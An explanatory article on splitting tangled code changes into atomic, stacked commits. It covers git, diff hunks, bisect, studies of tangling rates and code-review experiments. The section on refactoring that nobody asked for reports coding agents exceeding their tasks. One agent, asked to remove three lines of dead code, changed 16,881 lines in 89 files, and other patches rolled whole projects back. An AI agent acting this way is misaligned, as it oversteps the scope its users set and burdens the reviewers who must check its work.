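# Splitting mixed code changes into small, stacked, reviewable commits

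## Commits, diffs and changes that mix several purposes

A commit is a recorded step in a programmer's work on a program. Many project maintainers want every commit to serve one purpose, such as fixing one bug, but programmers rarely work on one purpose at a time. Someone fixing a bug may also rename a badly named function, add a small feature while the file is open, and submit everything at once. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands to deliver a finished change, now often submit a whole session's work as a single change. Programmers have long split such changes by hand into small commits that another person can review separately, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to automate this.

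### How programmers record and propose changes

A version control system keeps track of the versions of a set of files as they change. NSIDC's *Glossary*, a beginners' page from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center, names Git as the most popular. A project's files and their history are kept in a repository. A commit is one point in that history, with an author, a date, a message explaining the step, and a link to its parent, the commit before it. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states rather than changes, so each commit records how all the files stood at that moment. People also talk of a commit as a set of edits, which they can see by comparing the commit with its parent.

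That comparison is a diff, a listing of the lines removed and added between two versions. Here is a very short one, in which a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new:

```diff
-    reply = connect(address)
+    reply = connect(address, timeout=config.TIMEOUT_SECONDS)
```

A longer diff has several hunks, each a contiguous block of changed lines. A hunk is the smallest piece that most tools move between commits. The boundaries between hunks can be arbitrary. In an example from GNU's diff manual, one file contains the lines a, b, c and another contains the same lines in reverse order. If the program matches c, it lists a and b as removed above it and b and a as added below it. If it matches b instead, it lists changes to the first and third lines. Both descriptions are correct. The program compares lines of text without any information about why someone edited them, so two unrelated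 edits on neighbouring lines end up in one hunk.

A branch is a line of development that a programmer starts from the main version of the code. The programmer adds commits to the branch and leaves the main version unchanged until the work is ready to merge into it. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, the programmer then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The pull request's page shows the author's description, the commits, the full diff and the results of automatic tests. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, instead email each other patches, which are diffs with explanations attached. Google's programmers call their changes CLs, short for changelists.

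The next step is code review, in which other programmers read the diff, comment on particular changes, and then approve the pull request or ask its author to revise it. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends reading the diff one file at a time.

The way a team merges an approved pull request determines whether its commits stay separate. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three options. A plain merge keeps every commit. Squashing combines them all into one, so the main branch has no trace of the boundaries between them. Rebasing replays the commits on top of a different starting version, usually the newest state of the main branch, and keeps them separate and in a straight line. GitHub recommends squashing for a pull request that represents one logical change and has collected many small repairs. If an author has carefully divided the work into three commits,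 squashing removes that separation. Some teams therefore give each purpose its own pull request and arrange the pull requests in a stack, each built on the one below.

### A patch with six hunks

Take a small Python program that fetches pages from a server. The file `client.py` does the fetching, `cli.py` handles the commands that users type, and `config.py` holds the settings. A user complains that the program hangs forever when the server does not answer. A programmer fixes that, renames a confusing helper function on the way, raises the version number for the next release, and ends up with six hunks:

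| Hunk | Where | What the edit does | Intended commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | `client.py` | Fixes the timeout bug, so that the program stops waiting after a set time | Timeout fix |
| h2 | `config.py` | Adds the constant that h1 uses | Timeout fix |
| h3 | the test file | Tests the fix | Timeout fix |
| h4 | `client.py` | Renames the helper function | Rename |
| h5 | `cli.py` | Updates the call to that helper | Rename |
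| h6 | the version file | Raises the version number | Version |

The two-line diff above is h1. The intended split is {h1, h2, h3}, {h4, h5}, {h6}.

Sorting the hunks by file would not produce this split, because the fix and the rename both touch `client.py` and the fix is spread over three files. Some hunks also depend on others. Without h2, the constant that h1 uses does not exist, so the program fails as soon as it tries to connect. The two halves of the rename must be applied together, because after h4 alone `cli.py` still calls the helper by its old name, which no longer exists.

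### What counts as one purpose

A tangled change is a commit or patch that serves several unrelated purposes (some papers say "composite change"). Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, imagine a developer who finishes a bug fix, a feature and a code cleanup, then commits all three together. An atomic commit serves one purpose and is complete in itself. Untangling means dividing a tangled change into groups of edits with one purpose each.

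People tend to forget that a commit should also be complete. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* requires a separate patch for each logical change, but it also requires a single change to numerous files to stay in one patch. Git-Mastery's *Lessons*, a teaching site, gives the example of one typo that occurs in five files, which makes one commit. According to Google's *Small CLs*, tests belong with the code they test, which is why h3 is grouped with h1.

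An atomic commit also doesn't have to be short. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* allows a large new hardware driver to be a single patch if one line is enough to describe it. The same document describes a developer who posted his edits to a single file as 500 separate patches, which was not well received.

Experienced people disagree about where one purpose ends. In *Structure & Behavior PRs*, the programmer Kent Beck wants each pull request to change either the structure of the code or its behaviour, never both. A change of structure alone is a refactoring, which rearranges the code without changing what it does. Under Beck's rule, the rename in h4 and h5 needs a separate pull request from the timeout fix. Google is less strict. It says that moving or renaming a class should not share a CL with a bug fix in that class, but correcting a local variable's name can. Developers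 and reviewers judge the cases in between.

The helper function in the example is one of those cases. It matters more than a local variable, because another file calls it, but less than a class. If its old name was `fetch_with_timeout` although it never set a timeout, and that is why the bug went unnoticed, then the rename is arguably part of the fix, and {h1, h2, h3, h4, h5}, {h6} also looks reasonable. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) accept this kind of disagreement as normal: one developer keeps a small cleanup with the fix that motivated it, and another separates the two. Herzig and Zeller allow that a corrected typo may be part of a fix from the developer's point of view, but they would not count refactored code as fixed. The three-way split of the six hunks is therefore a good answer but not the only one, although putting h2 in the version commit would be wrong by anyone's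 standard.

### What a mixed commit makes harder

Now suppose the programmer puts all six hunks into one commit with the message "Fix timeout, rename helper, new version".

People who maintain large projects mostly think that tangled changes cause trouble during development, although Herzig and Zeller thought they did not and worried instead about the researchers who later analyse the history. The maintainers' first complaint is about review, because a reviewer has to check a rename and a bug fix in different ways. For the rename, the reviewer checks that the program still does exactly what it did and that every caller has the new name. The fix is supposed to change the program's behaviour, so the reviewer checks whether the time limit is sensible and whether the test would have caught the bug. In the mixed diff of `client.py`, the reviewer has to decide which of these checks apply to each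 of the six hunks, which is a nuisance. The Linux kernel documentation describes a worse case, a patch that fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some structures and reformats the code. Reviewers may well pass over such a patch, and the important fix gets lost. Kernel developers even keep moves separate from edits, so a patch that moves code from one file to another should not also alter that code.

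A mixed commit is also harder to undo in part. `git revert` reverses the effect of earlier commits by recording new ones, according to Git's manual, and it works on whole commits. Suppose the new time limit is too short for users with slow connections, and the team wants the old behaviour back for now. If the work was split into three commits, someone can revert the timeout fix and keep the rest. Reverting a single combined commit also restores the helper's old name, which breaks any code that has since called it by the new one. It lowers the version number as well, so two different releases could carry the same number. The alternative is to remove the three hunks by hand.

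The third problem arises when someone has to find a fault whose origin nobody knows, which is the job of `git bisect`. The user names a bad commit, which has the fault, and an older good one without it. Git then checks out a commit about halfway between them, setting the files to that version, and the user builds the program, tests it and marks the commit good or bad. If it is good, the fault came in later, so Git drops the older half from the search; otherwise it drops the newer half. In an example in Git's manual, 675 revisions remain after the first choice, with roughly ten more steps needed, and 337 remain after the next answer. The search can run unattended if a script does the testing.

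Histories branch and rejoin, so "halfway" needs a definition, and Couder (2009), in *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, supplies it. Let N be the number of commits still under suspicion, and let a(X) be the number of those that lead up to commit X, counting X itself. If X tests good, a(X) commits are in the clear. If X tests bad, the other N − a(X) are. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the best commit to test is the one with the largest value of

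min(a(X), N − a(X)).

In a straight line of eight commits, a binary search for a fault tests the fourth commit first, which rules out four commits as the source whether the test passes or fails. This assumes that a single commit introduced the fault and that every commit built on it is faulty too.

The search can narrow a failure down to a commit, but not to a hunk within it. Suppose a nightly script that uses the example program begins to fail, and the cause is somewhere in the last 200 commits. About eight tests lead to the mixed commit, and then someone has to read all six hunks. The new time limit might cut off slow replies, or the script might call the helper by its old name or check the version number. Had the programmer split the change, the search would have ended at, say, {h4, h5}, with two hunks to read. Even if everybody on the project split every commit in three, increasing the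 range from 200 commits to 600, the search would take only one or two more tests, since log₂ 3 is about 1.6.

But a careless split can make the search inconclusive or misleading. If h4 goes into one commit and h5 into the next, the command-line program does not work at the first commit, and anyone bisecting has to skip it. If the skipped commit is next to the faulty one, Git cannot determine which of them introduced the fault. The Linux kernel documentation describes a subtler problem, in which a developer adds a large mechanism over several patches and switches it on only in the last. Bisection then points to the last patch even if the mistake is in an earlier one, because the behaviour changed only when the mechanism was switched on.

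Finally, people read the history long after the review. Someone who maintains last year's release may want only the timeout fix. They can copy it across if it has its own commit; otherwise they have to extract it. Researchers who count bugs per file will see a mixed commit whose message mentions a fix, and will mark `cli.py` as having had a bug when it only got a new function name. Herzig and Zeller worried about this kind of error. Lin and colleagues describe another reader, the developer or agent who searches the history for an example to copy. A feature often needs edits in several places, and if the first attempt misses one, a later commit has to repair it. If that repair is inside an unrelated commit, the searcher may find only the incomplete original, copy it, and repeat the bug.

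### Committing along the way, or splitting at the end

A programmer can make atomic commits during the work or split a mixed change afterwards. Making them during the work means fixing the timeout, writing the test and committing before starting on the rename. Git lets the programmer choose which edits go into the next commit, and `git add -p` presents them hunk by hunk. Google favours writing small changes from the start because splitting a large one afterwards can be a lot of work.

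Programmers change direction as they work. The programmer might first set the time limit in `cli.py`, commit that, see that it belongs in `client.py`, and move it. The history then has one commit that adds the time limit to `cli.py` and another that removes it from there, and a reviewer gains nothing from reading either. An agent may also misunderstand the request, build the wrong thing, receive a correction and backtrack, as Lin and colleagues describe.

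Kernel developers therefore prefer the other approach of finishing the change, looking at it in its final form and then dividing it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, they want self-contained changes and "not the path you took" to reach them. Git's *Rewriting History* covers how to reorder, squash and split existing commits. Programmers can easily combine the two approaches by making rough commits as a safety net while they work and tidying them up before anyone else looks.

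Splitting a finished patch, by hand or with a tool, means putting each hunk into exactly one group so that applying the groups in order produces the same final code. Six hunks can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and twelve hunks in more than four million, even before considering the order of the groups. Most of these divisions make no sense, but no mechanical test can reliably pick out the sensible ones. Herzig and Zeller point out that whether two code changes are unrelated is undecidable in general. The question runs into the halting problem, which is that no program can work out for every other program whether it will ever finish. Untangling tools therefore rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that are right often enough to be useful.

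## How often human and agent changes are mixed

No program can determine whether two edits belong together, so researchers have to read commits and judge how many are tangled. Their estimates for human programmers range from 7% of the bug fixes in one project to half of all file changes in a different study, mostly because they counted different things. The evidence on coding agents is newer, more limited and partly contradictory.

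### Reading commits one at a time

Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects. They took only commits whose messages named a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request in the project's tracker), because an outsider can hardly tell what a commit was for without one. They called a commit tangled if its message named several issues or mentioned extra work such as formatting and cleanup. They also read the code of commits that fixed exactly one reported bug, and they classified a commit only if they had no doubt about it.

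By this standard, 5.8% to 11.9% of the issue-fixing commits and 7.1% to 19.8% of the bug fixes were tangled, depending on the project. (The paper gives the upper figure for bug fixes as 15%, 16% and 20% in different places, but its project-by-project results support 20%.) Nearly three quarters of the tangled commits combined only two tasks.

Because of the no-doubt rule, Herzig and Zeller left 2,498 of 3,047 bug fixes undecided. They called 298 tangled and 251 atomic. The share of tangled fixes would be about 10% if all the undecided ones were atomic, and 92% if they were all tangled. The published rates are therefore lower bounds, as they acknowledge. The classified fixes split roughly evenly, but those were the obvious cases, so half isn't a fair estimate of the overall rate.

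In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) examined 453 revisions from four other Java projects, excluding any that changed a single line. They mostly counted purposes from the developer's message, and read the code when the message was unclear. They found that 78 revisions (17%) were composite, meaning they had more than one purpose. The rate was 8% in Ant, a build tool, and 29% in JFreeChart, a chart-drawing library. JFreeChart's revisions were also much bigger, averaging 145 changed lines against 26 in Ant, and the other two projects fell in between on both measures. A bigger commit has more room for a second purpose, but four projects are too few to prove a trend.

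### Labelling every line

Both counts can miss a commit that mixes purposes if its message doesn't mention the mixing. If the six-hunk patch had the message "Fix timeout", a reader who relied on messages would probably classify it as atomic. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, judged individual lines instead. They recruited dozens of other researchers and had four people independently label each of the almost 290,000 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. A line could be part of the fix, a test, documentation, a refactoring, a whitespace change or an unrelated improvement. They accepted a label if at least three of the four people chose it.

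The bug fix accounted for 25.1% of the lines, tests for 39.6% and documentation for 14.0%. In production code, which excludes tests and examples, the fix accounted for 49.2% of the lines. That share was 75% in the median commit; the overall figure is lower because a minority of commits contained a lot of other material. Allowing for statistical error and disputed lines, Herbold and colleagues estimate that the fix makes up 22–38% of a typical commit and 60–93% of its production code. Their abstract has slightly different ranges, 17–32% and 66–87%.

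Less than three quarters of a typical bug fix is tangled, because that figure includes tests. Google's rule keeps a test with the code it tests, and Herbold and colleagues call this kind of mixture benign. They would label h3 in the six-hunk patch as a test, although it belongs in the timeout commit. Mixtures that a maintainer would object to are much rarer in their data. The labellers agreed that 3.7% of production lines were refactoring and 0.6% were unrelated improvements. Agreed refactoring appeared in the production code of 7.8% of commits, and unrelated improvements in 2.9%.

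These last figures may be too low, because the labellers could not agree on 8.9% of all lines and 14.3% of production lines (the abstract gives about 11%). Accidental mislabelling explains only part of this. From the cases where one person disagreed with the other three, Herbold and colleagues estimate that people mislabel about 7.5% of lines by accident. That would leave at most 8,450 lines without agreement, and the real number was at least three times as large. Most of the disputes in production code were over whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement, which is the same question as whether renaming the helper belongs to the timeout fix.

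### Why the rates differ

Herbold and colleagues also review earlier studies, including two that counted files. Kochhar and colleagues (2014) found that 28% of the file changes in bug-fixing commits were unrelated to the fix, while Mills and colleagues (2020) found that 50% were.

| Study | What they counted | What they treated as mixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Zeller | Bug-fixing commits | Several issues, or extra work; doubtful cases not counted | 7–20% of commits |
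| Tao and Kim | Revisions of two or more lines | Several issues, mostly going by the message | 8–29% of revisions |
| Kochhar and colleagues | Files in bug-fixing commits | Files that did not help correct the bug | 28% of file changes |
| Mills and colleagues | Files in bug-fixing commits | The same, plus all purely added code | 50% of file changes |
| Herbold and colleagues | Lines in bug-fixing commits | Everything except the correction itself | 66–75% of lines, depending on the disputed ones |

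The tangled share of the six-hunk patch depends on the unit counted and the definition used. By commit it is 100%, because the whole patch is one tangled commit. By file it is 40%, because two of the five files, `cli.py` and the version file, have no part in the timeout fix, or 60% if the test file is also counted as outside the fix. By hunk it is half, or two thirds if the test is counted as outside. Mills and colleagues used an unusually wide definition because they wanted data for tools that find the faulty file from a bug report, and no tool can find a fault in code that does not exist yet.

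Much of the disagreement disappears once the definitions match. When Herbold and colleagues counted Java files roughly as Mills and colleagues had, they got 39–48%, close to the earlier 50% and well above the 28% of Kochhar and colleagues. When they counted only refactorings and unrelated improvements in production code, they found them in 12–35% of bug fixes, which is compatible with the lower bound that Herzig and Zeller reported. That range is probably the best single estimate available for human programmers, but it describes bug fixes in established open-source Java projects and may not hold for new features or other languages.

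### What mixing does to bug statistics

Herzig and Zeller wrote that tangled changes "do not cause trouble in development" and that nobody should forbid them, since they make sense to the developer. They did not test the first claim, and the kernel's maintainers would disagree with it. They did measure how tangled changes distort bug counts, the same kind of error as counting a bug in `cli.py` when it never had one.

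They counted the bugs in each file twice, once in the usual way and once after a program had split the commits they knew to be tangled. On average, the count changed for 16.6% of source files. They describe these files as "incorrectly associated with bug reports", which overstates the result, because most of the files kept at least one bug. Among files with any recorded bug, only 1.5–7.1% dropped to none. The split had a larger effect on the lists of the most bug-prone files. Between 6% and 50% of the files on a list dropped off it, depending on the project and the length of the list. These figures are estimates because the program split some commits incorrectly, and both counts included thousands of undecided commits that were left unsplit.

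*The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2016), a follow-up study, examines whether such errors harm defect prediction, in which a statistical model learns from a project's history where bugs are likely to occur. Tangling had no significant effect on models that only predict whether a file has any bugs. Models that predict the number of bugs (regression models) were 5–200% more accurate when the researchers trained and tested them on untangled data. The earlier counts suggest a reason for this difference, since splitting the commits changes the number of bugs in many files but removes the last bug from very few, which leaves most of the yes-or-no labels unchanged.

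### Agent pull requests beside human ones

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison between agents and people. It matches 567 pull requests that carried the line "Generated with Claude Code", which Anthropic's coding agent adds to its descriptions, with 567 that lacked the line, by the same developers in the same 157 projects. The agent's pull requests date from February to April 2025, and some of the human ones from up to ten months earlier.

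| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed (median) | 2 | 2 |
| Lines added (median) | 48 | 24 |
| Lines deleted (median) | 7 | 8 |
| Words in the description (median) | 355 | 56 |
| Share of merged pull requests with a single commit | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Share with more than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |
| Share closed without merging | 16.2% | 9.0% |

The agent wrote more code but did not spread it over more files. The row on purposes is the striking one. For it, Watanabe and colleagues read 213 merged agent pull requests and 221 human ones and gave each as many labels as it needed. Their labels treat tests and documentation as separate purposes, and the most common combinations were a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix with its tests, which most reviewers want to see together.

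Of the 213 agent pull requests, 85 had several purposes and 40 had a test label. A rough correction for tests is to assume all 40 were among the 85 and subtract them, which leaves 45 mixed pull requests, or 21% of the total. The same subtraction leaves between 8% and 12% of the human pull requests. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Documentation might account for much of the rest, since 22.1% of the agent's pull requests had that label, against 14.0% of the human ones. A description six times as long also gives a labeller more purposes to find. The agent probably did mix purposes more often than people did, but by a smaller margin than 40% to 12%.

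Agents and people were about equally likely to put all their changes in one commit. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 14,998 commits to Java files in 12,256 agent pull requests, or about 1.2 each. That average mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex, which produced 94% of the pull requests. The other agents made more commits per pull request, about 2.0 for Cursor, 2.6 for Devin and 3.2 for Claude Code, although Claude Code had only 27 pull requests. When a mixed pull request arrives as a single commit, the reviewer has no commit boundaries to help separate the changes.

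Maintainers sometimes reject agents' pull requests for being too large. Of the 92 agent pull requests that maintainers or authors closed without merging, Watanabe and colleagues attribute three (3%) to size, and the closing comment on one of those asked for smaller, more focused pull requests. The real number could be much higher, because 59 of the 92 were closed without any explanation. They did not sort the human rejections by reason, so it is unclear whether agents' pull requests are rejected for size more often than people's.

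*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that agents' patches are twice as large as people's on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of a benchmark in which agents resolve real issues in Python projects. It credits this claim to *Refine after generation* (Luo and colleagues, 2026), but doesn't specify whether "large" refers to lines, files or hunks, or whether it describes the average patch or the typical one. The claim is weak evidence because it is second-hand and has no unit. It agrees with the 48 added lines against 24 in the Claude Code data, but a patch twice as long can still have one purpose.

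Jiang and colleagues also measured patches from a benchmark in which an agent develops an old version of a project over several rounds until it passes the tests of a later version. The median patch changed seven files in both of their sets, with 21 hunks and 350 added lines in one set and 24 hunks and 265 added lines in the other. These patches are far bigger than the pull requests from early 2025, but each one combines several rounds of work on a large assignment, and there are no human patches for comparison. They are examples of what an agent produces on a long task when nobody asks it to divide the work.

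### Refactoring that nobody asked for

In agents' work, researchers have most often measured the mixing of refactoring into bug fixes and features, because a program can detect it. RefactoringMiner compares two versions of Java code and lists operations such as renaming a variable or moving a class. Horikawa and colleagues ran it on the agents' commits and found 51,412 refactorings, 36.6% of them in 1,882 commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. Those commits were about one in eight of all the commits studied.

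The true share of silent refactoring could be considerably higher. Horikawa and colleagues counted a message as mentioning refactoring if it contained a word from an established list, which includes any word that begins with "fix" or "add". If an agent had committed the six-hunk patch as "Fix timeout", they would have counted the renamed helper as declared. There is also an error in the other direction. When Herbold and colleagues checked an older version of RefactoringMiner against their human labels, 21.6% of the lines it marked as refactoring were part of the bug fix. The study of agents also has no comparable count for people, so it can't show whether agents refactor silently more often than people do.

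*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and found that human patches include refactoring more often than agents' patches do. The study used 128 Java issues from a benchmark, each a bug or feature request that the project's developers had already solved. Three agent programs, each run with twelve language models, produced 3,691 usable patches for the same issues. RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in 36.7% of the human patches and 21.4% of the agents' patches, with averages of 1.75 and 0.66 refactorings per patch. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of any model, at 28.8%. The rate also varied by agent program, from 14.7% to 25.9%.

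This is good evidence against the idea that agents can't leave surrounding code alone, at least when someone gives them one well-defined issue. It is weaker evidence about long sessions in which a user asks for one thing after another. Many of the agent patches also failed to resolve their issue, whereas all the human ones succeeded, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The agents' refactoring was not always needed, since in half of the agent patches that included refactoring, the human developer had solved the same issue without any. Jiang and colleagues cite this study to support their statement that agents' patches are often tangled, but they leave out that the human patches were tangled more often.

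Averages also hide the occasional enormous patch. Tian and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to remove three lines of dead code from a public project and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another case, the task was to raise a time limit in an unreliable test, and the developers had to tell the agent to keep its changes to an absolute minimum. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, not to show how often such patches occur, but the benchmark contained similar accidents. Two patches rolled a whole project back to an earlier version, changing 476 and 111 files. RefactoringMiner counted the rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings, nearly half as many as in all the other agent patches together, and the researchers removed both patches from the data.

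### What nobody can see from outside

All of these figures come from public repositories or benchmarks built on them. In public repositories, researchers can recognise an agent's work only if it carries a marker. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, searched for branch names that begin with "copilot/", "codex/" or "cursor/" and for lines that name Claude as co-author. They kept only projects with at least 100 GitHub stars and stopped at August 2025. Such a search misses agent-written code if a programmer deletes the marker and commits the code under their own name. Some of that code may be among the pull requests counted as human in the Claude Code comparison, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

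Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote three quarters of its new code and that its engineers check the output, according to Jiang and colleagues. That figure doesn't measure how large the changes were, how many commits they had or how often they mixed purposes, and none of the studies here measured this inside a company. Google's rules on small changes may make agents' work there tidier than most open-source projects require, while a team in a hurry may accept a whole session's output as it comes. The public comparison is also becoming dated, because Watanabe and colleagues sampled the first nine weeks after Claude Code's release and agents now take on much longer jobs.

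## How much change a reviewer can take in

People who ask for small commits often conflate two claims. The first is that reviewers do better work when they read less code at a time. The second is that they do better when each piece has a single purpose, even if the total amount of code stays the same. Splitting the six-hunk patch into {h1, h4, h6} and {h2, h3, h5} would halve the size of each review, but each half would still mix the timeout fix with the rename. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, although the best-known number cited for it is not well supported. The second claim rests mainly on two small experiments, and neither showed that reviewers catch more bugs.

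### Where the 200-line limit comes from

Common advice is to review at most 200 to 400 lines at a time. The numbers come from a study at Cisco Systems by Smart Bear Software, which sells a code review tool. Smart Bear summarized the study in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on AgileConnection. For ten months, ending in 2006, 50 Cisco developers used the tool to review every change to a conferencing product. The data covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear found that defect density, the number of defects reviewers logged per thousand lines, dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. It concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

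The study's strength is its realism. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the reviews were of production code, not done in an academic setting. The study's weakness is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Five logged defects are a density of 50 per 1,000 lines in a 100-line change, but only 5 per 1,000 in a 1,000-line change. The reviewer of the longer change may have missed 45 defects, or that change may have been mostly moved code with few defects to find.

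Smart Bear interprets low defect density in two opposite ways. In large reviews, it takes low density to mean that reviewers missed things. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand and density was also very low, and there Smart Bear concludes that authors had already found their own mistakes. It checked the second interpretation by reading 300 annotated reviews, in which reviewers often argued with the author's notes, but its summary mentions no such check for the large reviews.

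The review sizes are also odd. If the two totals describe the same code, the average review had 1,280 lines, more than three times the supposed maximum. A few enormous changes could account for much of that average. The developer Conley complains that the study doesn't report how large some of its reviews were. Smart Bear admits that the summary leaves out the statistical methods and controls, and refers readers to the company's book.

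Smart Bear also recommends reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after about an hour. The time limit is partly arithmetic, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. In *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, Baum and Schneider use other research to argue similarly that reviewers can properly review only so much in one sitting, because they miss more when they read too fast and their concentration fades. That argument is sound, but it gives no universal number of lines, because the right speed depends on the code. A reviewer can check 400 lines of mechanical renaming in a few minutes and may need an hour for 40 lines that coordinate several threads.

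According to Google's guide to small changes, 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, but the reviewer decides. For the main study of reviewing at Google, *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues interviewed 12 people, surveyed 44 and analysed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Other researchers cite it as evidence that companies nearly always review very small changes. It is good evidence that a huge company can work this way, but it can't show that small reviews catch more bugs because it doesn't compare them with large reviews of similar code.

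By these standards, the agent patches that Jiang and colleagues measured are large but not extreme. Their medians of 265 and 350 added lines fall between Smart Bear's preferred limit and its maximum, though half of the patches were larger than these medians.

### Planted bugs in small and large changes

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) took three real changes to a text editor written in Java, one small and two large. They planted extra defects in the changes, because measuring the share that reviewers miss requires knowing how many there are. Fifty people, nearly all professional software developers, reviewed the small change first and then the two large ones in random order. They worked in a web browser with no time limit.

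| | Small change | Large refactoring | Large feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time in minutes | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Lines read per hour (from the averages) | about 220 | about 1,230 | about 520 |

The defects in the small change might have been easier to find, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single type of defect, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change. In the large refactoring, they caught one such defect 36% of the time when they reviewed that change before the other large one. The other comparisons gave similar results. This is the best evidence for the first claim, and it's much stronger than the Cisco study because the number of defects was known.

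These results don't support a particular limit on the size of a change. Reviewers found the same share of defects in the 490-line change as in the 233-line one, probably because much of the longer change was moved code while the shorter one had more complicated logic. With only three changes, we can't tell whether detection falls steadily between 31 and 233 lines or drops at some point in between.

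The small review always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain much, since reviewers caught the swapped arguments about as often in the second large review as in the first. Another 37 people finished the small review, with worse than average results, but gave up during a large one. The defects were also far denser than usual, and one participant said they rarely saw code that bad.

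Baum and colleagues found little support for the common explanation that a large change overloads the reviewer's memory. They tested the memory of 45 of the participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that can only be spotted by combining several parts of the code, but the correlation was weak (0.24, where 1 is perfect). For all other defects, it was practically zero. If overload were the main problem with large changes, the performance of people with low scores should have dropped the most when the change got bigger, but the data showed no clear sign of that.

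The reviewers may have tried less hard on the large refactoring. They read it more than five times as fast as the small change, a speed at which Smart Bear would conclude that reviewers aren't really looking at the code. Review time was the best predictor of how many defects a person found, of everything the researchers measured. The researchers leave open whether overload, haste or low motivation was responsible. A team can keep changes small whatever the cause, but if the cause is haste, reviewers who took their time might do nearly as well on a large change.

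The weak memory result still matters for how to split a patch. Suppose h2 sets the timeout constant to 30000, as if it were in milliseconds, and h1 passes it to a function that expects seconds. Each hunk looks fine alone, and a reviewer must see both to notice that the program will now wait more than eight hours. Someone who splits the patch purely by size could put h1 and h2 in different reviews, making the bug harder to find than in the original patch. A good split keeps such hunks together, so even someone who only cares about size has to consider each hunk's purpose.

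### The same code, divided by purpose

To test the second claim, researchers have to keep the code the same and change only how they divide it. Tao and Kim did this with 18 computer science students and 12 mixed changes from open-source Java projects, averaging 38 changed lines. Each student reviewed six changes as the usual list of files and the other six as a list of edits that a program had grouped by purpose. Half of the students used the grouped view first and half used it second, so that differences between people would largely cancel out.

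The students answered questions about each change, such as what issues it addressed, whether any edit broke the general pattern, or whether anything was wrong with it. One change, from the build tool Ant, contained a real bug. The developer had renamed a function's parameter, but the line that stored the value still used the old name, so the function never stored the value passed to it. Ant's tests didn't catch the bug, and the developer fixed it two revisions later. In the grouped view, the faulty edit was in a group with almost no other edits.

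The students scored 9.40 on average with the groups and 7.94 without them, an 18% improvement with a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if grouping had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The students took longer with the groups, 40.6 minutes compared with 35.9. The p-value for time was 0.81, but Tao and Kim only tested whether grouping made people faster, so the result doesn't rule out that it made them slower. They suspect the students needed time to get used to the unfamiliar view.

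There are two reasons to discount the gain in correctness. First, Tao and Kim used only the 54 of their 78 changes that their program had split exactly as human judges did, so the experiment tested good splits and left out the other 31%. Second, the questions favoured the grouped view. A reviewer who has to describe the issues that a change addresses already has part of the answer if the edits are sorted by issue. This is a real benefit, because reviewers do have to work out what the issues are, but it is different from finding more bugs.

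In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) directly measured the bugs that reviewers found. They recruited 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students, who first learned the code of a small Java arcade game by adding three features to it. Each person then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files on GitHub, where the researchers had planted three defects. The lines came from two changes, one that gave an enemy new behaviour and a refactoring that moved a method from the individual enemy classes into their shared parent class. Fourteen people received both changes in one pull request with one commit, and the other 14 received a separate pull request for each change. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, after balancing for experience and knowledge of the game.

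| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |
| Median time to the first defect | 304 seconds | 297 seconds | 0.79 |
| Median further time to the second defect | 222 seconds | 375 seconds | 0.17 |

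The people with the split version found slightly fewer of the three defects, which surprised the researchers. The difference is well within chance. With 14 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.8 fewer defects per person to about 0.4 more, which would be a fairly large benefit. Only one of the 28 people found the third defect. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that splitting helps reviewers find bugs, but it was too small to refute it.

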